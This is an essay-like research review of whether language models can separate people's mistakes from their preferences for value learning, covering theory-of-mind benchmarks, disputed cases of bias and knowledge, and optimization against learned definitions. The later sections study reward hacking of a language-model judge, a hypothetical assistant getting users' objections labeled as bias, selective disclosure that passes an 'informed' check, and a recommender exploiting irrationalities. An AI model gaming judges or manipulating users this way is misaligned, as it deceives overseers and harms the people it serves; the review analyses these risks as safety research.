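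Nguyen and Salim used a single benchmark and a single exchange with each model, and tested no closed frontier models. The evidence from instructions has another weakness: the right answer is always yes, so a program that always answered yes would score 100%. The researchers shuffled the order of the options, which rules out a preference for the first option but not a preference for "yes". They suggest that later work add questions such as "I believe X. Do I not believe X?", which would help to settle whether models have that preference.

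### Keeping track of who knows what

People rarely say what they believe, so a value learner usually has to infer it from what they could have seen or heard. The classic test of this ability is the false-belief task, in which someone puts an object in one place and leaves, someone else moves it, and the subject has to say where the first person will look. Michal Kosinski's *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024) tested models on 40 newly written false-belief tasks. To solve a task, a model had to get all eight versions of it right. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children.

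Small changes to these stories could make models fail. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Tomer Ullman altered a story in which a character sees a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and believes the label. Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn, yet GPT-3.5 often still answered that the character believed it held chocolate. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) uses further alterations. In one, Jake fills a shoe box with toys, closes it and writes "nike shoes" on it himself, so the label shouldn't fool him. The paper concludes that reasoning before answering makes models more robust.

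More recent models do much better on the basic task, at least if they are large. A study in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested models for the "curse of knowledge", the tendency to let what you know affect your judgment of what someone else believes. GPT-5 showed none of it and assigned close to 100% to the container where the character would expect the object to be. GPT-4o-mini assigned that container only 12% to 35%, apparently because it answered where the object could be instead.

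Small open models remain weak. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested 41 open-weight models and found that only 34% were sensitive to what a story implied about a character's knowledge. Larger models were more sensitive, but none fully accounted for the effect in people. (People aren't perfect either. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a human score of 83% on the false-belief questions in one such set.)

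The same 41-model study found that models closely resemble people in one respect. Both are more likely to attribute a false belief to John after reading "John thinks" than after reading that John looks somewhere. In everyday English, speakers often use "thinks" to hint that they have doubts, whereas saying "knows" commits them to the claim. The size of the effect in people is within the range found in the models, so patterns in language alone could explain it. Models seem to learn the connotations of these words from pretraining more fully than they learn to work out who saw what.

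Longer conversations are harder for models. In 2023, Kim and colleagues released FANToM, a set of conversations in which people come and go, so some miss part of what the others say. Researchers ask a model what a participant believes, who could answer a given question and who has heard a given fact. Under the strictest scoring, a model gets credit for a conversation only if it answers every question correctly. The best model in 2023, GPT-4, scored 12.3 percent.

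An undated rerun on 2026 models, *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, reports a score of 67.4 for GPT-5.5, still well below the human score of 87.5. The rerun used 174 of the 870 question sets, and a language model graded the answers. Models did best when choosing between two stated beliefs and worse when listing everyone who knew something, whereas people's scores barely changed with the format. Claude Opus 4.8 said one participant had heard a story that was told before he arrived. GPT-5.5 tended to make the opposite error, leaving people off a list unless the conversation explicitly confirmed that they had understood.

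Some of the remaining gap comes from flaws in the benchmark. In one conversation, Collin tells Elena about a family tradition. After Elena leaves, he greets a newcomer, Nina, as though she were Elena. The official answer is that Collin believes Nina doesn't know about the tradition. A model answered that Collin believes Nina does know about it, since he seems to have mistaken her for Elena, and this may well be right.

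### Using a belief to predict and judge an act

A model can identify a belief correctly and then fail to use it. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, wrote 1,147 two-sentence stories to test for this. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the till. The researchers ask a model whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay or report the mould, and, once she has paid, whether paying was reasonable. Random guessing would score 50% on each question. They kept a story only if three people agreed on every aspect of it. A later version of the paper also tested GPT-5.

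| Model (year of release) | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview (2024) | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

A score of 15.3% is far worse than guessing, so GPT-4o must have been judging most of these acts by a consistent standard, most likely what the model knew instead of what Mary knew. Or the models may have taken "reasonable" to mean "a good idea, as it turned out". Either way, the verdict would mislead a value learner that relied on it, because Mary's reasoning was fine and only her information was incomplete.

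The errors in prediction are just as serious, because they enter P(a | s, R), the likelihood from which the learner infers what people want. If a model expects shoppers who dislike mould to report it, and Mary pays, the learner will conclude that Mary doesn't mind mould. This may help explain why Gelpí and colleagues' inverse planning system did so badly on questions about people with false beliefs.

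Reminding a model of its own answer about Mary's awareness made it much more accurate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on predictions and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgements. GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 82.8% on predictions, but only to 42.2% on judgements. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental states had almost no effect on the three models Gu and colleagues tried it on, and asking them to think step by step had mixed effects. In one story, Emily's neighbour sees her carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned at length about the danger and predicted that the neighbour would call animal control, but never mentioned that the neighbour couldn't see the snake.

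In October 2026, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß investigated whether models lack the reasoning needed to apply a belief or have it and fail to use it (*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*). On the *SimpleToM* stories, Llama-3.1-8B recognized what characters knew 99.4% of the time but correctly predicted their behaviour only 28.9% of the time. A reminder raised its accuracy on behaviour to 63.2%, and adding a little training on a related question and its answer just before each test question raised it to 69.7%.

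When the researchers put related questions and answers in the prompt instead, Llama predicted correctly 66.0% of the time, an improvement, but its accuracy in judging whether acts were reasonable fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. They also used stories in which characters' mental states change from scene to scene, with seven or eight possible answers to each question. Even with a table of what each character thought and felt, the best model answered only 42.2% of the questions correctly, so its errors weren't only failures to retrieve the relevant beliefs.

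Saxena and colleagues caution that improvement after seeing answered examples doesn't prove a model already had the ability, because it may have learned something from the examples. They also caution that a model that keeps failing may still have the ability, since a different prompt might work. Their three models had only about 7 to 20 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to frontier models. Scores also depend on the testing method. Gu and colleagues had put the same Llama model at 54.6% on judgements, about twice the later figure.

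### An ability that models don't use by default

For the definitional problem, a failure that an instruction can correct is much less serious than a missing concept. One sentence of instruction raised the models' accuracy by 30 points, which wouldn't have happened if they had no notion of belief separate from truth. A designer also has an advantage over an ordinary user, because the designer can work out the right question once and use it in the value learner for millions of acts.

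But forbidding fact-checking isn't enough, because the learner needs both the fact and the petrol drinker's belief to recognize his mistake. A sensible design would get separate answers about what he believes is in the glass, what is in it, and what someone with his belief would do. Ordinary code would then compare them. The reminders that Gu and colleagues used, the most successful remedy in their study, are a step in this direction. Still, an error in any one of the three answers can make the verdict wrong.

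These mistakes are unlikely to cancel out, because most of the errors in KaBLE and *SimpleToM* are biased towards the facts as the model understands them. A value learner that inherits this bias will overestimate what people know, and so will mistake actions that come from ignorance for evidence of preference. Collecting more behaviour would only make it more confident in that mistake, as with the second bottle of petrol.

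A model's defaults matter most when nobody thinks to ask it about beliefs. A developer who uses a language model to reward a drinks-serving system might ask it only whether the customer was well served. GPT-5 scored 98.5% on questions about Mary's awareness, but it might still not take her ignorance into account when asked a broader question. A developer who tested only the narrow question wouldn't discover this, so developers need to test the notion in the form in which the system will use it.

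A working definition of "believes" therefore consists of a model and a prompt. The same ten models acknowledged 37.2% of false beliefs under one instruction and 80.7% under another, and nothing in the models shows that either figure reflects their real notion of belief. Nguyen and Salim could tell which instruction was better because everyone agrees on the right answer when someone sincerely says "I believe that X". But a designer who wants a model to judge whether going to the party was a mistake has no agreed answer to check the prompt against.

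## Cases where people disagree about what counts as bias or knowledge

People disagree about whether going to the party was a mistake, and more training can't give a language model a consensus that doesn't exist. A model that had learned exactly how competent speakers use "mistake" and "know" would match their judgments where they agree, but it would have no shared judgment to match where they disagree or have never had to decide. It might still call the party a mistake if asked, but that answer would come from the wording of the prompt, the majority opinion in its training text or the developer's later adjustments.

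Sometimes people who know all the facts still disagree about whether a word like "mistake" applies. Sometimes they would agree if someone specified the standpoint, for example whether to judge a dieter's dessert by what she wanted at noon or by what she wants at dinner, but the word itself doesn't specify it. And sometimes a situation is so new that nobody has used the word for anything like it. A model can report the disagreement in the first case and give a verdict for each standpoint in the second, but in the third there are no human verdicts to report.

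A probability alone doesn't show whether the uncertainty comes from missing information or from disagreement about what counts as a mistake. A model may put the chance that an act was a mistake at 50% because it lacks a fact, such as whether the person had read the label. It may also give 50% because it has all the facts and predicts that half of all people would call the act a mistake. More evidence would help with the missing fact, but it wouldn't settle the disagreement.

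Existing tests of language models provide little evidence about edge cases because test builders usually remove them, as Gu and colleagues did. Removing them is sensible when a test needs right answers. The closest thing to an exception is iHuman Lab's work on helicopter accidents, in which models did very well on slips but much worse on pilots' habitual rule-breaking.

### Choices that people defend

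In the early 1950s the French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices that people still argue about. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) gives a version with large prizes, which is easiest to follow as a lottery with 100 tickets, one of which will win.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
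| Gamble 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, and gamble 4 to gamble 3. But tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble you pick within each pair, and without them the two pairs are identical. The "sure-thing principle" holds that outcomes you'll get either way shouldn't affect your choice. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, includes this principle, and no utilities can produce the popular pattern. Preferring 1 to 2 means that

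0.11 × u($500,000) > 0.10 × u($2,500,000) + 0.01 × u($0)

and preferring 4 to 3 means exactly the reverse.

People disagree about whether the popular pattern is a bias. Leonard Savage, whose own theory included the sure-thing principle, chose it when he first saw the problem. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden recount in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* that he then convinced himself that he had made an error. Allais thought the pattern was reasonable. His view is understandable, because gamble 2 gives up a certainty of being rich, while in the other pair you will probably get nothing whichever gamble you choose.

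In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether arguments would change people's minds about the independence principle. They gave 29 subjects a version of Allais's problems, showed them the case for the opposite choice, and asked them to choose again. Violating the principle was still the most common pattern. The sample was small and the money was imaginary, but a repeat with 147 people and real payments had similar results, with about 41% violating the principle both before and after seeing the arguments.

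That total stayed steady even though many people changed their minds. Of the people who had broken the principle and then read Savage's argument, 53% came to accept it. Of those who had obeyed it and then read Allais's argument, 38% stopped obeying it. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people about the principle in general terms, and 83% wanted their choices to follow it. Three quarters of those people then broke it. When they saw the conflict, 34% changed their choices, 16% gave up the principle and the rest did neither. If a mistake is defined as a choice the person would take back on reflection, then what counts as a mistake in these studies depends on what people reflect on and whose argument they read.

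Infante and colleagues describe a proposal by the economists Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker for a physician who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's answers to a survey about hypothetical risks. The physician would fit a model that allows for psychological distortions in how the patient weighs probabilities and losses, set those distortions to the values that expected utility theory implies, and choose with the corrected model. This is essentially value learning, since it estimates the patient's planner, removes what it treats as mistakes and acts on the preferences that remain. If the patient would still side with Allais after hearing Savage's argument for expected utility, the correction overrules a considered view about risk when the patient cannot object.

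### Shortcuts that save effort

The word "bias" also has two defensible meanings. In *Varieties of Bias*, Johnson (2024) defends a functional view, on which a bias is any assumption that leads us to one conclusion when the evidence fits several. For example, our visual system assumes that light comes from above, so we see a flat shaded circle as a bump or a dent. The functional view counts this assumption as a good bias because it's correct in most situations, even though it misleads us about the picture. The philosopher Thomas Kelly reserves the word for systematic departures from a genuine norm. This is closer to what people usually mean when they criticize something as biased, but it requires agreement on which norms are genuine.

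Some psychologists favor a "resource-rational" norm, under which a shortcut is sensible if finding a better answer would take more time and effort than it's worth. Infante and colleagues treat not buying from the cheapest energy supplier as one of the few uncontroversial mistakes, because the product is identical and everyone would rather pay less. But if comparing tariffs takes an hour, you'd pay $20 to be spared that hour, and you expect to save $15, then you're right not to compare.

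Disagreement over the word "bias" does no harm in the case of tariffs, because an assistant that can compare them without any effort from the user should do so on either view. It does more harm when someone always buys the same brand of everything. An assistant that sees this as status quo bias will keep suggesting alternatives, and considering them takes up the attention that the habit was saving.

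### The dieter's dessert

A woman on a diet tells her digital assistant at noon that she'll skip dessert that evening. At dinner, she asks it to order the cheesecake. She knows the price, the calories and how it tastes, so she isn't choosing it out of ignorance.

The evening order may be the mistake, made because she was hungry and saw the dessert trolley. If so, a helpful assistant would remind her of the plan and offer fruit. Or the noon plan may have been the mistake, because she underrated the pleasure of dessert while sitting at her desk after lunch and made a stricter rule than she needs. In that case the assistant should order the cheesecake without reminding her of the plan, and it might suggest a looser diet. Suppose the right act is worth 1 to her and the wrong act is worth −1.

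| | If the evening order is the mistake | If the noon plan was the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Remind her and offer fruit | 1 | −1 |
| Order the cheesecake without comment | −1 | 1 |

If p is the probability that the evening order is the mistake, reminding her has an expected value of 2p − 1 and ordering has an expected value of 1 − 2p, so reminding her is better only when p is above ½. The assistant will therefore remind her if its model puts p at 0.51 and order the cake if its model puts p at 0.49, even though the two models barely differ in how they use the word "mistake".

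*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) discusses the same structure, in which a person picks one option ahead of time and the other when the moment comes. Some people trust the earlier choice because it was made away from temptation. Others trust the later one because they think we appreciate a reward properly only when it's in front of us and intellectualize too much from a distance. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that choices alone can't resolve this, which agrees with Armstrong and Mindermann's more general result that some normative assumption has to come from outside the behaviour. A language model's training text contains both views, for example in diet books and in accounts by people who regret their years of dieting.

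### How economists handle mistakes

Economists who evaluate policies have worked on this problem for decades. They traditionally judged a policy by whether people got what they would choose, but this stops working when choices depend on things that shouldn't matter. In one experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, students who had just been given a coffee mug valued it at a median of $7.12 when deciding whether to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The difference looks irrational, but we can't tell from it whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

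Bernheim and Rangel propose a method that leaves open what counts as bias or knowledge. They separate the options a person has from the circumstances of the choice, such as the time of day or the wording of the offer. An option x counts as better than y, written x P\* y, only if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the circumstances.

This relation can't form a cycle. Suppose fruit beat cheesecake, cheesecake beat ice cream, and ice cream beat fruit, and assume the dieter picks something when offered all three. Whatever she picks, the option that beats it was also available, so by definition she would never have picked it. Bernheim and Rangel can therefore always find options that nothing else beats, and they never overrule a choice that the person makes consistently.

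The method does little to help the assistant choose for the dieter, though. She picks fruit at noon and cheesecake at eight, so the method ranks neither above the other. If she would never pay $12 for a slice that she could have for $8, the assistant can rule out overpaying, but it still has no basis for choosing between fruit and cheesecake. To rank them, someone has to discard one of her choices. According to Infante and colleagues, Bernheim and Rangel suggest removing choices made in circumstances that impair a person's attention, understanding or ability to carry out a plan. The assistant would then order whichever dessert she picked in the remaining choice, so the result depends on what someone counts as impairment, which is about as hard to define as "mistake".

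It may seem that we could avoid the conflict by building the time into the options, so that "cheesecake chosen by her at eight" and "cheesecake chosen by her at noon" are different things and she is perfectly consistent. Bernheim and Rangel explain why that backfires for anyone who acts on another person's behalf. The assistant can offer only "cheesecake chosen by the assistant", which she has never accepted or refused, so her past choices no longer provide any guidance. (Bernheim's views have moved since. Bernheim, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, no longer agrees completely with all of his earlier positions.)

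Other economists want a definite answer. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized "nudges", describe bad decisions as ones that people wouldn't have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. The adviser then has to work out what people would have chosen under those conditions. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification, and object that it assumes an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Nobody has explained how this agent reasons or why its preferences would be consistent.

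They illustrate the objection with Joe, who is more likely to choose cream cake when it is displayed prominently on a cafeteria counter. If Joe had the intelligence of Einstein, the memory of a supercomputer and the self-control of Gandhi, but was otherwise unchanged, it's hard to see why the cake's position would have to stop affecting his choice. Joe doesn't reason his way to fancying a piece of cake, so better reasoning may have nothing to correct.

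*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by appealing to structural rather than procedural rationality. Roughly, this means asking whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how the person arrived at them. This approach would remove the need for an inner agent. But wanting fruit at both times is as coherent as wanting cheesecake at both times, so the assistant can't decide which to order by checking for coherence.

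The objection also applies to value learning, because splitting a person into a reward function and a planner looks a lot like splitting them into an inner agent and a shell. If Infante and colleagues are right, the question of whether an act reflected a mistake or a preference sometimes has no answer, and a language model's confident answer would then be made up.

### Knowing, luck and leaving things out

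On a traditional definition, you know something if you believe it with good reason and it's true. Edmund Gettier challenged this in 1963 with cases in which such a belief is true only by luck. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which John sees what he takes to be a sheep in a field and concludes that there is a sheep there. The animal is a dog, but a real sheep is standing elsewhere in the field, out of his sight. John's belief is true and he has good reason for it, yet most philosophers deny that he knows there is a sheep in the field.

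In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich reported that students with East Asian backgrounds were more willing than those with Western backgrounds to say that people in such cases have knowledge. Later studies in many countries mostly failed to find this difference, so disagreement between cultures is probably not the main difficulty here.

Experts disagree about how to define knowledge. Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 people, about half philosophers and over a third computer scientists. Among the philosophers, 49% rejected the idea that knowledge is just true belief, while 52% of the computer scientists accepted it. Definitions that also require a justification, or an honest and successful effort to find the truth, were accepted more often overall, but none by more than 62% of either group. People can disagree about a definition and still agree about nearly every case,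 so the survey is only weak evidence that they would use the word differently in practice.

Definitions of knowledge sometimes lead to different conclusions. When Fierro and colleagues questioned the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it said that platypuses are mammals, that they lay eggs, and that mammals don't lay eggs, as a schoolchild easily might. If knowing something requires your other beliefs to be consistent with it, the model doesn't know that platypuses are mammals, but if it requires a correct justification, the model does know, because it gave a sound one when asked.

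Gettier cases probably matter least for a value learner. John will walk towards the sheep whether or not we say he knows it's there, so a learner that tracks his beliefs can interpret what he does without deciding whether he knows.

A more important disagreement is whether knowledge depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Suppose that two customers read "nut-free" on a muffin's label, and that one label in a thousand is wrong. One customer merely dislikes nuts, and the other could die from eating them. Some philosophers think both know that the muffin is nut-free, because they have the same evidence, but that the allergic customer should check anyway. Others think that knowing takes more evidence when more is at stake, though they disagree about whether the stakes that count are the customer's or those of the person describing her. Experiments on how ordinary people use "know" have had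 mixed results. A designer can avoid much of this dispute by replacing "knows" with the probability of an error and the harm it would do. If the muffin is worth 1 to each customer, and eating a nut would be a loss of 2 for one and 100,000 for the other, the expected losses are 0.002 and 100. The second is far more than the muffin is worth, so the assistant should warn the allergic customer whether or not we say she "knows" the muffin is nut-free.

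That substitution doesn't help when someone has chosen which facts to share. Suppose a lender truthfully tells a borrower that the first year's payments are low, that there's no joining fee and that most customers renew, but doesn't mention that the interest rate triples in the second year. The borrower is informed if that means having true beliefs about whatever she was told, but not if it means knowing what matters to her decision. If she plans to repay within six months, though, the later rate hardly matters, and she is informed in both senses. So we can't tell whether she knows enough until we know what she wants, and the value learner was supposed to use the notion of knowledge to find out what she wants.

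### When the situation is new

Some researchers have hoped to keep concepts and values apart. In work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), they look for ways to make an AI system truthfully report what it has worked out about the world, including things that people can't check. Developers would train the system on factual questions about many scenarios, such as "Is the diamond on the pedestal?", but not on questions such as "Should we go ahead with this plan?" People would use the answers to judge the plan by their own values, so the system would need to learn human concepts but not human values.

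Robert Miles's *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values*, which draws on conversations with Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Adam Shimi, argues that learning human concepts from the training questions can't work far from the training scenarios. A complicated plan may lead to situations in which our concepts break down. People then revise their concepts, and how they revise them depends on what they care about. The training questions are designed to leave that out, so a system could learn our present concepts perfectly and still be unable to predict how we would extend them.

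For example, suppose everyone wears an earpiece that answers any question within a second, and a man hasn't asked what is in the glass he's been given. People have never had to decide whether someone like him knows what is in it. If we care about whether he can protect himself, we may say that he as good as knows, since he could easily find out. But if we care about whether he agreed to drink what is in the glass, we'll say that he doesn't know.

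Miles only sketches the argument, but it seems right about concepts like this one. It counts less against pretrained language models than against ELK, because the text they learn from contains a lot of information about people's values. A model might predict how we would extend "know" to new cases by predicting what we would care about. But this is circular, as it was with the borrower, because the learner is still trying to find out what people care about. People often reason this way. They start with a rough idea of what a friend wants, use it to recognize her mistakes, and then use those mistakes to improve the idea. But if they misjudge what she wants early on, they can also misidentify her mistakes and treat them as evidence for the original misjudgement.

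### Living with edge cases

Disputed cases matter even though they are probably rare in ordinary conversation. People want an assistant's help with diets, debts, drinking and promises, where disputed cases are concentrated, and rarely need it for clear cases. Even if only one act in a thousand were disputed, a system that interpreted a million acts a day would meet a thousand such cases daily. A system that searches for high-scoring options may meet them even more often, because its search doesn't sample acts at random.

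A cautious designer could have the system act only where all the reasonable readings agree, much as Bernheim and Rangel do. This works well when doing nothing is a safe option, but fails when there's no way to do nothing. Thaler and Sunstein imagine a cafeteria director who knows that people take more of whatever she displays prominently. Wherever she puts the cake, the arrangement favours some choices over others. The dieter's assistant is in a similar position, since it should keep quiet at eight o'clock only if the noon plan was the mistake.

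In many cases the best solution is to ask the dieter, because she has more right than anyone else to decide, even if there was no fact to discover. But her reply may depend on when she is asked. Infante and colleagues describe a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, who let workers choose a free snack for delivery a week later. Workers were more likely to choose something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them would be hungrier, whatever time of day the snack would arrive. The dieter could settle in advance which of her answers should count, but that decision could also depend on the time of day she made it. And in the repeat of Slovic and Tversky's experiment, many people changed their answers after reading a single argument, so a system that explains the question before asking it can influence the reply.

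Armstrong's own proposal is concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept sensibly beyond the situations in which it developed. He explains it to Filan in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. In his toy example, a system learns from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". The face and the word always agree, so the training data doesn't show which one matters. When the system later meets a smiling face marked "sad", it should detect the conflict and generate several candidates for what the training was about. The notion of knowledge could present the same problem. Being told something and understanding it usually go together, but a person who clicks "I agree" under forty pages of terms has been told the terms and may not understand them.

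Once a system has found the candidates, it can look for an outcome that does tolerably well on all of them. Armstrong suggests, as a placeholder, adding the logarithms of each outcome's scores on the candidates. Suppose one candidate is that the dieter cares about taste and another is that she cares about her diet. Cheesecake scores 9 for taste and 1 for diet, skipping dessert scores 1 and 9, and strawberries score 6 and 8. Adding logarithms ranks the options by the product of their scores, so strawberries rank first with 48, and the other two get 9 each.

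This works because strawberries partly satisfy both candidates. Filan asks about candidates that are exact opposites, and Armstrong accepts that the method doesn't really work for those. He argues that a person who wanted the reverse would have left some sign of it, so a system can ignore reversals for which it has no evidence. That seems reasonable for arbitrary reversals, but the dieter has left signs of both wishes. If the assistant must either remind her or not, the choice that satisfies one candidate will frustrate the other.

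Armstrong regards asking people as a stopgap for current systems. He thinks choosing among candidate extensions of a concept is easier than getting the right one onto the list. He is fairly hopeful, because people have extended concepts successfully before. For example, the belief that "all men are created equal" led fairly directly to votes for women. But some concepts can be extended in more than one way. "Hot" now has one meaning in physics and another in the study of how things feel, and neither is wrong. Armstrong doesn't claim that any theory guarantees success, and the experiments he describes so far use simple images. He also grants that we use our values to judge whether an extension is good, and that those values have to be extended too.

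## What happens when a system optimizes against a learned definition

In *Learning values versus learning knowledge*, Armstrong argues that an AI that has to make chocolate bars and complete the definition itself will choose whatever fits and is easiest to make. It may then have two concepts of a chocolate bar. It uses one, perhaps any collection of more than one atom, to decide what to make. It keeps the other, the ordinary concept, which Armstrong calls "Schocolate bar", because it still needs to understand people. The AI could therefore pass any test of whether it knows what a chocolate bar is and still make something else. Armstrong compares this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it.

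Richard Loosemore, then at Wells College, replied that Armstrong had built the failure into his example by leaving a term underspecified. He said that all definitions are incomplete and that people cope with them very well. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, he had already called this class of scenarios logically incoherent and predicted that an AI built this way would detect the fault itself. Another commenter, drawing on Loosemore, compared an AI whose goals can't use its growing knowledge to a car whose wheels fall off when you press a button on the dashboard. Someone could build one, the commenter argued, but it would take more work and nobody would have a reason to.

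Armstrong answered that designers have to write an AI's goals before it understands language. Even an AI that understood language from the start would need something besides another English sentence to make it act on what we say. A reader proposed the goal "create things which the maximum amount of people understand to be a chocolate bar". Armstrong said this only rephrased one natural-language requirement as another.

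Pretraining has removed the first of these difficulties, since a language model understands "chocolate bar" before anyone gives it a goal. The second remains, and developers often deal with it by building something like the car with the dashboard button. They train a model on the scores of a reward model, or of another language model acting as a judge. They usually keep the judge fixed during training, because if it changed too, a rising score might mean either better behaviour or a more lenient judge. But a fixed judge's definition of good behaviour doesn't update as the model learns.

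### The arithmetic of search

Suppose a learned definition wrongly gives the top score to one plan in 100,000. If a system draws n plans independently, and each has the same chance ε of being one of these errors, the chance that it meets at least one is

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−εn)

If ε is 1 in 100,000, the probability is about 0.1% for 100 plans, 63% for 100,000 and over 99.99% for a million. The definition is equally accurate in all three cases. Only the optimization pressure (how hard the system searches for high-scoring options) changes.

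If a value learner used the same definition only to interpret a million past acts, it would make about ten errors on average. Those errors would hardly matter, because nobody chose the acts for how the definition scores them. The same definition can therefore work very well for understanding people and still be a poor target for optimization.

How likely a system is to choose a wrongly scored plan depends on how many sound plans score just as well. In this example, one plan in every 100,000 is a bad one that gets the top score, and the system picks at random among the top scorers. If nine sound plans in every 100,000 also get the top score, it will choose wrongly about one time in ten. If only one sound plan in a million does, it will choose wrongly about ten times in eleven. People most want help when good plans are hard to find, which is also when the system is most likely to choose a bad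 one.

The independence assumption is rarely true. A million variations on one plan amount to far fewer than a million independent attempts, so the formula may overstate the system's chance of finding an error. But a system that learns from its scores moves towards whatever scored well, so after one plan gets a high score by mistake, the system will try more plans like that one.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied this second kind of search. They trained a small language model on maths problems, with another language model judging its answers against a reference. Before training, they measured how often the model produced each of 14 kinds of empty answer that some judges are known to accept as correct, and how often this judge accepted each kind. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of answers that earn an undeserved reward in that way. In all 12 main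 runs in which the model came to exploit the judge, the first kind of empty answer it exploited was the one with the highest product. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified the right kind in 6 of the 12.

So ε depends on the system as well as on the judge. Systems may never find a serious flaw in a judge, yet one may find a modest flaw within hours because its ordinary behaviour already comes close to it. The model exploited flaws only on hard problems, where an empty answer might be the only one in its group of eight to earn a reward. This fits the arithmetic about scarce good plans.

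Reassuringly, Lyu and colleagues had to plant the flaws by fine-tuning the model on them. The original model produced such answers only 19 times in 174,760, and in control runs without planted flaws it exploited none within 300 training steps.

### "Mistake" and "knowledge" as targets

A rule that lets a system overrule people only when they are mistaken is only as protective as its definition of "mistake". For example, a savings assistant might be rewarded for higher returns and required to obey its user unless a language model attributes her objection to bias. Psychologists have named so many biases that one will fit almost any refusal. If she refuses to move her money, it might be status quo bias if she likes things as they are, loss aversion if she mentions the risk, or overconfidence if she says she knows better. The assistant needn't lie to the model, because some accurate summary of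 what she said will probably be labeled as bias, and an assistant optimized strongly enough for returns will find that summary. If she keeps protesting, her protests may be classified as further signs of bias.

A definition of "informed" can fail even when everything the borrower is told is true. The lender in the earlier example mentions the low first-year payments but not the rate that triples in the second year. If there are 20 true facts about a loan, the lender can choose among 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 sets of facts to disclose. If one set in 100,000 leads a language model to certify the borrower as informed when she has missed something crucial, there are about ten such sets. Software that can test every set will find them all, so the independence assumption no longer matters. If borrowers who miss the crucial fact sign more often, a system rewarded for signatures will favour those sets.

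The true rate is probably higher than one in 100,000. Models tend to overestimate what people know, as the tests with Mary and the mouldy crisps showed, so many more than ten sets might pass.

### Whether a system should know our weaknesses

An AI's knowledge of human irrationalities is more dangerous than its knowledge of human values, according to Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*. To illustrate this warning, they simulated a recommender that offers a user one of 1,000 videos each day and earns a reward if the user watches it to the end. Five features of a video concern what the user enjoys, such as its genre and storyline. Another five play on irrationality, such as cliffhangers. Let Δ_R be the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and Δ_p the distance between the video's tricks and the tricks that work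 on this user. Then

P(user watches to the end) = e^(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

value of watching to the user = 10 − 100 × Δ_R²

where zero is the value of doing something else. A well-chosen trick keeps the user watching just as effectively as a good story does, but it gives the user nothing.

| Recommender (average over 150 simulated users) | Videos watched to the end | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Knows preferences and irrationalities, maximizes watching | about 77% | about −2.4 |
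| Picks the video the user would most enjoy | about 46% | about +3 |

Gorman and Armstrong also gave some of the watch-maximizing recommenders only part of this information. One given only users' preferences did the least harm at first, because it could keep people watching only by offering things they liked. It did more harm as it learned to exploit their irrationalities. One given only users' irrationalities at first exploited them as fully as it could, then did somewhat less harm as it learned what people liked.

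The simulation gives the warning only limited support. The ranking follows almost directly from the assumption that tricks are worth nothing to the user. Withholding information from a recommender also only delayed the problem, since the partly informed ones all drifted towards −2.4 as they observed what people watched. The recommender that served people well had ample information, and did better because its goal was different.

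It is also hard to keep a pretrained model from learning about human biases, because its training text describes them at length and usually labels them as biases. A model without this knowledge couldn't identify the mistakes that a value learner should discount. A designer can still avoid rewarding the system for outcomes that it could produce by exploiting a bias, such as a viewer watching to the end.

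### What reward models bring with them

The errors that a search can find are unevenly distributed. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested whether four reward models and three language models acting as evaluators overvalue length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers so that each pair differed mainly in one of these features, then asked three people to judge each of 100 pairs per feature. The models preferred the version with more of the feature in over 60% of cases, and their choice conflicted with the human majority in 39.4%.

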